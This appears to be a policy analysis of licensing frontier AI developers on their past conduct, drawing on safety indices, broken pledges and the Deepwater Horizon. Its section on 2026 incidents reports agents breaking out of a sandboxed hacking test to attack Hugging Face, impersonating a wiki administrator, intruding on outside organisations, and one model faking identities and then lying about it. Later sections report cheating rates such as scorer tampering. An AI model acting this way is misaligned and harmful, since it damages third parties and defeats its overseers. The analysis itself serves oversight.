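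Another reply is that the cost of computing already keeps most firms out. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. If tests, audits and security cost a developer $30 million, they would add 3 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion run, which would hardly decide whether investors back it. They would add 60 per cent for a company that can do useful work with a $50 million run. Sacks's argument about fixed costs is therefore strong only if the threshold is low.

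Supporters also point out that many incumbents have fought regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, which would have applied mainly to companies like them. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign network with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. If these rules reliably protected a lead, the leaders would presumably have been keener on them. But an incumbent with expensive safeguards may gain from a rule that forces its rivals to match them, even while those rivals lobby against it.

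Doing nothing also favours incumbents. METR, an independent evaluator, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. A company with the best model can use it to build the next one and pull further ahead without a regulator's help. Of the measures the laboratories have proposed, the waiting period is the most likely to narrow that advantage. The current alternative is not a free market either, since the administration shares its release framework only with participating companies. Sacks's approach of relying on liability alone would do least to deter the firms least able to pay for the harm, because a start-up with few assets has little to lose in a lawsuit over a catastrophe.

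### Why a test of past conduct is easier to capture

Incumbents can influence the design of a model test, but a newcomer can still take the same test and pass. When the test is of a developer's past conduct, incumbents also supply the evidence and largely shape what counts as good evidence.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the laboratories could come to define good practice. CAISI would develop its methods with the firms it measures, and the annual audit would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. A company that promised little and kept every promise would therefore have a better record than one that promised much more and missed a single deadline, even though the second company's models might be safer.

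Even an honest incumbent may recommend the wrong things. Amodei says that when Anthropic committed to a fixed list of safety requirements, items of very little importance could take up 95 per cent of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. Anthropic could revise its own policy, but a licensing authority that had written such a list into its scoring rules would keep rewarding companies for the years they had spent on the wrong tasks.

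A developer also decides which near misses to investigate and how to describe them. OpenAI's blueprint would let companies redact public reports to protect security and trade secrets. Khan suggests filing an unredacted copy with a regulator so officials could check what was removed. That would make an incumbent's record more reliable, but a newcomer would still have no record to show.

Timing may be the easiest advantage to miss. Suppose a 2027 law required companies to have two years' experience with embedded evaluators before training a frontier model. Anthropic, which brought in METR in October 2026, would qualify in October 2028. A company founded in 2027 could not qualify until 2029, and then only if an evaluator agreed to spend two years in a firm that was not yet allowed to do frontier work. Closing all the leading laboratories for two years would be unthinkable, so every incumbent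 would ask for an exemption for its existing operations and would probably get it. The newcomer would have no operations to exempt. An incumbent could lengthen or shorten its lead over newcomers by choosing when to support the law and how many years of experience to suggest.

Amodei writes in the November essay that "our track record validates the overall strategy", and cites occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Those choices may well be good evidence of how the company will behave, but a newcomer has had no lead to give up, so it cannot produce such evidence however careful it intends to be.

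The reply about computing costs fails here, because an investor can pay for a newcomer's chips, security and audit but cannot give it a record of safe development. Anthropic itself was a newcomer in 2021, when former OpenAI employees founded it, and Elon Musk founded xAI only in 2023. Like DeepSeek and Moonshot, neither could have shown a record of its own when it started. Anthropic might have passed a test that counted the records of individuals, because several of its founders had worked on OpenAI's largest models.

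## What the frontier developers' records show so far

In December 2026, a licensing authority judging the leading AI developers on their past conduct could draw on published promises, several years of test reports, grades from outside reviewers and accounts of some alarming accidents from the summer. But the developers wrote most of this material themselves, and some wrote far more than others, so an authority that took it at face value would often be measuring how much a company talks about safety.

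### What a developer's file would contain

Outsiders can check some of the evidence much more easily than the rest.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who can check it now |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to governments and the public | The developer | Researchers, by comparing promises with published documents |
| The safety framework and changes to it | The developer | Anyone can compare versions, but few can see whether staff follow them |
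| Safety test reports | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Anyone can check the date, but repeating the tests requires access to the model |
| Incidents | The developer or the victim | Victims, and officials in California and the EU who receive reports |
| Treatment of whistleblowers | Current and former staff | Courts and journalists |
| Outside evaluators' findings | The evaluators | Other evaluators, if the developer lets them in |

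It is hardest to check whether a company follows its own framework. Illinois will require audits that could settle this, but not until 2028. For now, evaluators invited by the companies do some of this checking. In October 2025 METR published reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and of OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, an open-weight model. The OpenAI review included METR's recommendations and the company's response to them, which is the sort of detail a regulator would want. If a company doesn't invite evaluators, its record won't include such criticism.

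Evidence about whistleblowers is patchier still, because people who have signed agreements not to criticise their employer may say nothing. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from such agreements, which had put their shares at risk, and Anthropic stopped putting similar clauses in its severance agreements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta has a reasonable written whistleblowing policy but undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The index found no published whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai.

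### Two attempts to score the developers

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing and security, and nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 on 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

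The study gave credit only for what companies had made public. It acknowledged that a company might keep a promise without publishing evidence, or might not be free to release information it had shared with a government. Some of the 11 companies may therefore have protected their weights well without disclosing how, and received the same score as a company that did nothing. Such secrecy would be sensible, since a detailed description of the defences could help a thief.

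The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader assessment. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, from risk assessment to governance, weighing the 37 indicators as they thought best. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

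| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The top of the ranking has been fairly stable. Anthropic also led the 2024 edition, with a C, while the other five companies got a D+ or lower and Meta failed, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post. The other companies' positions have changed more. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so a licence decision based on xAI's winter grade would have been out of date by the summer.

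No developer has done well in the area that matters most for a licence meant to prevent catastrophe. In the winter edition, every company got a D or an F for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's (Fortune, 2025). The best grade for it in the summer edition was a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI. An authority that compared developers only with one another might therefore license the best of them despite a poor grade.

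The index would also work poorly as a pass mark. If the authority required a C, worth 2.0, Google DeepMind would pass by 0.01 points. If one of the seven reviewers had graded it one step lower throughout, it would have failed with about 1.97. The three companies that passed would be three of the richest incumbents, and a firm too new to have published anything would have no chance of passing.

Some of the indicators have little to do with safe development. A company can gain credit for answering the institute's survey, for its stance on AI regulation and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised. A campaign group may reasonably want to know this, but a public authority that used such indicators would be rewarding companies for their political opinions. It would then face the same First Amendment problem that threatened the Center for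 AI Policy's reputation score.

Differing views on military work cause a similar problem. The panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", while the Pentagon had penalised it for limiting military use. The two judgements concern different conduct, but an official who simply counted complaints about Anthropic would hold both against it.

The five companies that answered the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) are also the top five in the ranking. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, or reviewers may give higher grades when they have more information. Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01, so its answers could easily have put it fifth rather than sixth.

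### Weakened pledges and missed deadlines

Safety frameworks should be more useful than general promises because they are more specific. Several companies had pledged to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a dangerous threshold. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these pledges by the summer of 2026, in some cases by making them depend on competitors' actions. Its reviewers described a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the finding as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

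The institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change made in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It criticised OpenAI because its leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers, and Google DeepMind because it is unclear who could stop a release without the executives' agreement. It found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. By these measures, the highest-ranked company has a serious fault in its record, and the others have problems at least as bad.

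A company can also improve its framework while weakening one promise in it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates the first version of the company's framework to May 2024, the second to February 2025 and the third to September 2025. The institute credits the company with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its framework, but also lists it among those that weakened their pause pledges. An authority would learn nothing from counting revisions, so it would have to compare the texts and check when each change was made. A company that relaxes a limit a year before any model comes near it may have learned something, but the same change a week after a worrying test result would look much worse.

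The companies have a decent excuse for retreating from their pause pledges. A developer that stops while its rivals continue loses customers and influence, and the world may be no safer. A licence with the same conditions for everyone would remove that excuse. A company that abandoned a voluntary pause might therefore obey a compulsory one quite reliably, so its retreat is weaker evidence of how it would behave under a licence than it first appears.

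Whether companies met their deadlines is easier to judge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI produced a draft in time and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. The institute found that Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu, still had no published framework in the summer of 2026. It also urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. DeepSeek and Alibaba published no frameworks, but they had not signed the promise to do so.

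Safety reports have also been late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after its own policy's deadline. These lapses differ greatly in size, and outsiders know about the smallest, Anthropic's, only because the company reported it. Google has since published much longer reports. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent outside testing and on whether the model deliberately underperformed because it recognised a test.

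### The agents that got out in 2026

The most important incidents in the developers' records happened in the spring and summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) accessed computers they had no permission to use. OpenAI and Anthropic both had such incidents, but the public learned about each company's in a very different way.

In May thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored their instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes the site as an old wiki that the agents used as a message board while working together on tasks. On 26 May they began to edit under the name of one of its administrators. One account name differed from the administrator's only by a Cyrillic letter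 that looks almost identical to a Latin "e". The public heard about the incident in early September, and Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known for months. The European Commission had received an incident report from the company by 7 September.

In July, OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in an environment without internet access. They broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using a previously unknown software flaw. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the agents were looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part on 21 July.

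Anthropic disclosed that one of its recent models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October it reported further incidents, in which some of its agents exploited flaws on government websites (Dhar and Sedoc, *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, 2026).

The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing how well Anthropic and OpenAI models could attack computers when the models began what the institute called "sustained, unsanctioned activity" directed at real people. Semafor reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote malicious code, created false identities to press a software developer to accept it, and then claimed it had made an innocent mistake. The developers were responsible for how their models behaved, but the institute was running the test. A licensing authority would have to decide whose record the incident belongs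 on. If it blamed only the developers, they would have a reason to refuse government testers access to their strongest models.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework to make its reporting of model misbehaviour more regular, along with accounts of six more incidents, according to Wheatley (2026) in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. The company called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Says This Is When and How*, adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic had for years tended to wait and then describe several incidents in one report or in the documents for a new model.

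### How the European Commission responded

The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three intrusions. The office had already judged the documents that the companies provided voluntarily to be insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models.

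It is uncertain whether the law applies. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers these tests. OpenAI had not yet released the model that attacked Hugging Face, so a rule that takes effect when a product reaches the market might not cover it. Senator Romney's 2024 bill would have had the same gap, but a licence to train would not.

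On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month, though a final decision might slip into January (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later the Commission was still "assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in New York.

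A licensing authority should be careful about using an open inquiry against an applicant. The Commission has made no finding against either company, and a test that counted investigations would let a rival damage an applicant by filing complaints. Waiting for a decision would be fairer, although a developer may release several models in the meantime.

### Why the most open company can look the worst

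The Commission's requests concern only OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest-ranked companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. Their agents may be harder to contain, since both companies train some of the strongest models and test them on hacking. Other developers may also have had similar incidents that they missed or did not disclose. The public evidence is not enough to tell, and under a simple count of known incidents, a company that missed or concealed its incidents would look safe.

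A count of published incidents could mislead. In an invented example, agents at one company escape ten times in a year. The company detects nine of the escapes and publishes all nine. Agents at a second company escape 30 times, but it detects only six and publishes two. By published incidents, the first company looks more than four times as dangerous as the second, although its agents escaped a third as often.

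An authority could estimate the true figures by staging harmless escapes and seeing how many each company noticed. If the first company caught 90 per cent of them, its nine known escapes would suggest about ten in all. If the second caught 20 per cent, its six would suggest about 30. Inspectors would need access to the second company's internal records, because it published only two of the six. Staged escapes might also be easier to spot than real ones. Still, the method would give companies a reason to look for escapes, which a simple count discourages.

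Studies of published documents have the opposite bias because they reward companies for explaining themselves. So OpenAI came first on the White House commitments, and the five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places in its ranking. Combining both kinds of score would not cancel out the errors, because a company could publish a polished framework, answer every questionnaire and still not disclose its accidents.

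In the May incident, OpenAI's agents began impersonating the wiki's administrator eight days before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The institute's reviewers gave OpenAI the best marks of any company for risk assessment, in a report published two months before the incident became public. The documents available to them gave good grounds for the grade, such as OpenAI's broad tests and its use of outside testers.

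Judging how a company handled its incidents would be fairer than counting them. The authority could ask who discovered the problem, how quickly the company told the people affected, and whether the same thing happened again. OpenAI has a mixed record on these questions. Hugging Face made the July attack public before OpenAI did, and about 100 days passed between the first impersonations on the wiki and the news reports. But OpenAI volunteered six further incidents in September. Anthropic disclosed its own intrusions, which counts in its favour, though the authority should also ask when its staff first noticed them and when the three organisations found out.

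If OpenAI knew about the wiki by June, a prompt report could have warned officials that the company's agents were using outside websites to coordinate, weeks before other agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face. California's 15-day reporting rule may have applied, but those reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one or whether it thought the incident was serious enough to require one.

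A rule of this kind needs limits. If prompt reporting fully excused an incident, a company could have repeated serious accidents and keep a good record by reporting each one. It could also hide a serious incident among hundreds of trivial ones. The authority would also have to consider how severe the incidents were and how often they recurred, and reserve its harshest treatment for concealment.

### One company, very different models

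Independent tests of models avoid some of these problems, because the tester decides what to measure and publishes the result whether or not the developer likes it. Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

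Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent, the worst result of all. An authority that judged both models by their developer would be badly wrong about at least one of them. Gemini 4 is a newer generation, so Google may have improved, but Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which came out only six days before Neon, cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs. Anthropic's models also differ, with 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 14.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

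Some of these differences may be due to chance. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. But chance cannot explain the gap between Neon and Flash.

Without test results, the developer's name is still some guide to how often a model cheats. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, led by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8 per cent. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs, and models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A developer's age is a poor substitute for testing, since Google, one of the oldest AI developers, and xAI, one of the youngest, made the two worst models on the list.

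Developers' rankings also change with the hazard tested. When Gray Swan tested resistance to hidden instructions planted in the material an agent reads, Google's newest models were among the most resistant. In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. OpenAI and Anthropic also made the models that cheat least in Gray Swan's cheating test, which uses newer models and more ordinary tasks.

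OpenAI's results are especially hard to interpret. In July its agents attacked another company to get a better score, but four months later it released the model that cheats least. OpenAI may have learned from a serious failure, in which case the incident and its aftermath are good evidence of competence. Alternatively, Gray Swan's scenarios may miss the conditions in which the July agents misbehaved. A regulator could find out by running the newer model through the old hacking test in a better-sealed environment.

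None of these figures shows whether a developer protects its weights, listens to its staff or reports accidents, and a badly run company can still produce a well-behaved model. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers, although it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. An authority should use several testers and not rely on one that sells services to the firms it ranks.

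The spread among Google's models is above all a reason not to let a good record replace a test of the model when designing a licence. An authority that had skipped the test for Flash because of Google's long experience would have approved the model with the worst cheating result on the list. The record is more useful for deciding how far to trust the company's paperwork and how many inspectors to send.

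### The same test applied to Anthropic in 2021

Anthropic, which has the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, had money and a small staff in 2021 but no model, no customers and no record as a company. A rule requiring experience of safe frontier development would have excluded it and every other newcomer, although it could have entered under a rule that barred only proven offenders.

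Under a scoring system, the score Anthropic needed on the other criteria would have depended on whether the authority counted its founders' work at OpenAI. With the record worth 20 points out of 100 and a pass mark of 70, as before, Anthropic would have needed 70 of the other 80 points (87.5 per cent) if the authority had looked only at the company. If the authority had given it 14 points for the founders' work, Anthropic would have needed 56 (70 per cent).

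The founders had substantial experience to cite. Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI, and Tom Brown was the first author of the paper on GPT-3, then the best-known large language model. Several of them were at OpenAI in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages over nine months over concerns about misuse. Most of this was evidence that they could build powerful models, and weaker evidence of how they would run a company under commercial pressure. No developer had yet published a safety framework, and there were no safety indices or public reports of escaped agents. The authority would have relied mainly on CVs and references, and the obvious referee was OpenAI, which the applicants had just left to start a competitor.

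If an authority counted people's records, it would also have to decide whether the credit for GPT-2's cautious release stayed with OpenAI or went with the staff who left to found a new company, in which case OpenAI's score should have fallen. Giving both full credit would count the same conduct twice, and the total credit would grow each time a group left an established laboratory, without any additional safe conduct.

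Two later newcomers suggest that experienced founders are not enough. xAI started in 2023 with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading laboratories. Mistral started the same year with three founders from Google DeepMind and Meta. Like Anthropic, both companies would have had a strong case under a rule that counted people's records. In the summer of 2026 the institute gave Anthropic a C+ and the other two an F. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, also failed but scored slightly higher than Mistral. Four companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the index rewards disclosure as much as safety, but these grades suggest that experience at a leading laboratory does little to predict how carefully someone will run a new one.

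More specific evidence about individuals might work better. The authority could ask whether an applicant had ever delayed a release over a safety problem, reported an accident or signed a false statement. But most engineers never make such decisions, and colleagues may disagree about who deserves the credit. This rule would also favour people who had worked at an incumbent. The founders of a company like DeepSeek would have few such decisions to cite, however careful they were.

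There is a case for having kept Anthropic out, but it supports limiting the number of licences rather than testing past conduct. Developers that weakened their pause pledges cited competition, and every new laboratory adds to it, however good its intentions. Someone who thinks the race is the main danger might prefer three mediocre developers to six, even if one of the extra three is the most careful of all. A past-conduct test would limit numbers only by accident, and would leave the places to whichever firms happened to start first.

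The authority could also have let Anthropic begin under supervision. The company released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023, about two years after its founding. A provisional licence in 2021 would have given officials those two years to watch how it tested its models, guarded their weights and dealt with problems. By the release, the authority could have judged Anthropic on its own conduct instead of guessing from its founders' time at OpenAI.

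## The Deepwater Horizon: what a clean record can and cannot show

A developer that wants credit for its safety record is mostly asking for credit for the absence of disasters, and the Deepwater Horizon shows how little that absence can be worth. The rig, which BP hired from the drilling contractor Transocean, had gone seven years without a lost-time injury, one serious enough to keep a worker off the job. On 20 April 2010, its crew were finishing an exploratory well called Macondo in the Gulf of Mexico when oil and gas rushed up the well and exploded. Eleven workers died and more than four million barrels of oil escaped, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), which President Obama had appointed to investigate.

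Senior people from BP and Transocean were on the rig on the day of the blowout, partly to commend the workforce for having no lost-time incidents, according to *At the time of 2010 Gulf blowout, Transocean, BP, industry associations*, from the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents. Federal regulators had also given both companies prizes for their safety programmes over the years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). A licensing authority that scored applicants on experience, injury rates and official praise would have rated both companies highly.

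### Injuries and major accidents

Those marks would have measured the wrong kind of safety. The Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) separates personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and dropped objects, which are common and usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety concerns releases of dangerous materials or energy, which are rare but can kill many people at once. Gloves and hard hats lower the injury rate, but they don't help a crew notice gas entering a well. According to Insurance Journal (2012), Donald Winter, who chaired the National Academy of Engineering's inquiry into the blowout, called system safety "fundamentally different" from reducing lost time and making sure workers wear the right boots.

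BP could have learned this from an earlier accident. In March 2005 an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. The year before, BP's chief executive had praised the refinery's "best year ever" for safety because few workers had been hurt, although audits and inspections that year had found serious faults in its equipment and management. At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP set up and paid for an independent panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of BP's American refineries. It concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, as Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*.

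The Chemical Safety Board lists several similar cases. A Phillips chemical plant had gone several million working hours without a lost-time incident before explosions killed 23 workers in 1989. In 2010, a Tesoro refinery in Washington state won a national safety award a few weeks before a heat exchanger almost 40 years old burst and killed seven. These cases show that a plant can have a very low injury rate and still control major hazards very poorly. They cannot show how often plants with few injuries go on to have disasters, because they include no plants that avoided one.

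The companies' own statistics would not have helped an authority much. BP's 2009 safety report for the Gulf of Mexico gave figures for injuries, leaks and spills. It also listed overdue inspections and completed assessments of major accident risks, but gave no numbers for them. At Transocean, safety determined only 20 per cent of senior managers' bonuses, and the company measured safety by injuries, the potential severity of incidents and dropped objects. About seven months before the blowout, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, wrote to colleagues that he was "not convinced at all" that the company had the right leading indicators, since the ones it reported had nothing to do with preventing accidents.

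### The warnings before Macondo

There was better evidence than a clean record. A kick is an unwanted flow of fluid or gas into a well. It means the first barrier has failed and the crew must act. Transocean recorded 71 kicks on wells around the world in 2009. That December, oil and gas came up onto one of its North Sea rigs, and only the blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on top of the well, averted a disaster. The company did not fully pass on what it learned to crews elsewhere. On 8 March 2010, oil and gas flowed up the Macondo well for 33 minutes before anybody realised. BP did nothing about the slow response, according to the board's findings as reported in the Los Angeles Times, and six weeks later the crew again closed the blowout preventer too late.

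These precursor events look much more ominous now than they could have at the time. One company had 71 kicks in a year, so most kicks evidently end without disaster, and a simple count would not have picked out this rig. The 33 minutes were more revealing because they showed how the crew performed when the first barrier failed, which is close to what went wrong in April.

The Texas City refinery explosion was also a warning. A past-conduct test that counted major accidents anywhere in a company would have marked BP down in 2010, with some justification, because BP had developed a stronger risk management system after the explosion but had not properly applied it at Macondo. However, refining and drilling involve different staff, equipment and hazards, and most large oil companies have had a serious accident somewhere. An authority could hardly have refused permits to all of them, so it would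 probably have had to treat the explosion as a reason to inspect BP's rigs more closely.

The National Commission called drilling on the outer continental shelf "a privilege to be earned, not a private right to be exercised". Licensing rests on the same idea, but an authority has to know what counts as earning the privilege.

### What a run of clean releases can prove

The figure of 14 per cent given earlier for a developer with twenty clean releases comes from a short calculation. Suppose each release has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and that the releases are independent. The chance of getting through *n* releases without one is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A sceptic can ask how large *p* could be before a clean record would be a surprise, in the sense of having less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent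 upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Releases without a catastrophe | Upper bound on the chance per release |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. A developer with twenty clean releases may be extremely safe, but twenty are too few to prove it. To bring the bound down to one in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 clean releases, which would take 250 years at one a month. Pooling the releases of ten developers would cut that to 25 years, but the result would describe the average developer and wouldn't help in choosing between them.

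A licensing authority might settle for the easier task of judging whether an applicant is careful or careless. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent per release at a careful firm and 1 per cent at a careless one, and that the authority starts by treating the two kinds as equally likely. The careful firm has a 98.0 per cent chance of completing twenty releases without a catastrophe (0.999^20), and the careless firm has an 81.8 per cent chance (0.99^20). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a firm with such a record is careful is 98.0 / (98.0 + 81.8), or about 54.5 per cent.

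Twenty clean releases therefore raise the authority's confidence that a firm is careful only from 50 per cent to 54.5 per cent, even though a careless firm is ten times as dangerous as a careful one. It would take 326 clean releases to reach 95 per cent. A careless firm that made that many releases would have about a 96 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe, so an authority that relied on this evidence would usually identify careless firms only after they had caused one.

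### Why near misses say more

Precursor events happen often enough to tell firms apart. If 5 per cent of releases at the careful firm lead to a precursor event, compared with 30 per cent at the careless one, the careful firm has a 35.8 per cent chance of getting through twenty releases without a precursor, and the careless firm has a 0.08 per cent chance. Twenty releases without a precursor would therefore raise the probability that a firm is careful from 50 per cent to about 99.8 per cent.

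The authority should not insist on a spotless record, though. Even the careful firm has a 64 per cent chance of at least one precursor in twenty releases, so a rule of zero tolerance would reject most careful firms. The number matters more:

| Releases with a precursor, out of 20 | Probability that the firm is careful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 98.2% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 4 | 9% |

The percentages in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI developers. The gain also depends on two conditions that did not hold for the Deepwater Horizon.

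The authority relies on firms to notice and report precursor events. Suppose the careless firm notices and reports only one in ten. It then reports a precursor in 3 per cent of releases, fewer than the careful firm's 5 per cent. Its chance of having no reported precursors rises to 54 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the careful firm. If the authority understood this, it would give a firm with no reported precursors only a 40 per cent chance of being careful. If it took the reports at face value, it would be 99.8 per cent confident that the firm was careful, when the firm was more likely to be careless.

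Transocean required each crew member to hand in a card every day describing something safe or unsafe they had seen. Some wrote unnecessary cards to meet the quota, and safety meetings focused on the number of cards rather than their content. Others told the Chemical Safety Board that they had seen colleagues fired because of a bad card, so the workers who knew most had an incentive to leave things out. An AI developer that could lose its licence because of what it reported would have the same incentive.

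A lack of minor events is also evidence of a lower risk of catastrophe only if minor events and catastrophes share causes. The companies on the Deepwater Horizon carefully counted lost-time injuries. But if rigs with poor well control are no more likely to have such injuries than other rigs, a year without them is no evidence that a blowout is less likely. Similarly, an AI developer might have very few complaints about offensive answers because it has excellent content filters, and still guard its model weights badly.

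In April 2010, the month of the blowout, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard to help sort out which safety events matter at refineries and petrochemical plants. It divides process safety events into four tiers. The first covers leaks with the most serious consequences, such as a death or a large fire, and the second covers smaller leaks. The third covers occasions when a plant exceeded its limits and set off a safety system. The fourth covers the state of the barriers and how they are managed, including whether inspections happened on time. An AI equivalent might put an agent's attack on another company in the first tier, an attempted escape that a security barrier stopped in the third, and overdue security repairs in the fourth.

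The lower tiers give earlier warning, but they usually differ from company to company, so a regulator will struggle to compare firms on them. The Chemical Safety Board treats kicks as an exception, because they happen to operators all over the world and mean much the same thing everywhere. A past-conduct test for AI would need a similar event, one that every frontier developer has fairly often, that engineers can define the same way at each company, and that is plausibly connected to catastrophe. Attempts by agents to get around their restrictions may be the best candidate so far, but no authority has yet agreed on a definition, and developers that test their agents harder will record more attempts.

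### When every release is a new machine

All these calculations treat releases as repeated trials of the same thing, like throws of one die. Software engineers were arguing about a similar assumption in the early 1990s, when airliners began to use computerized flight controls. Aviation rules allowed some of these systems less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and two influential papers concluded that nobody could demonstrate such reliability in advance.

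In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. These figures assume that the chance of failure stays constant. If it varies, testers have to estimate it separately for each set of conditions, which takes even longer.

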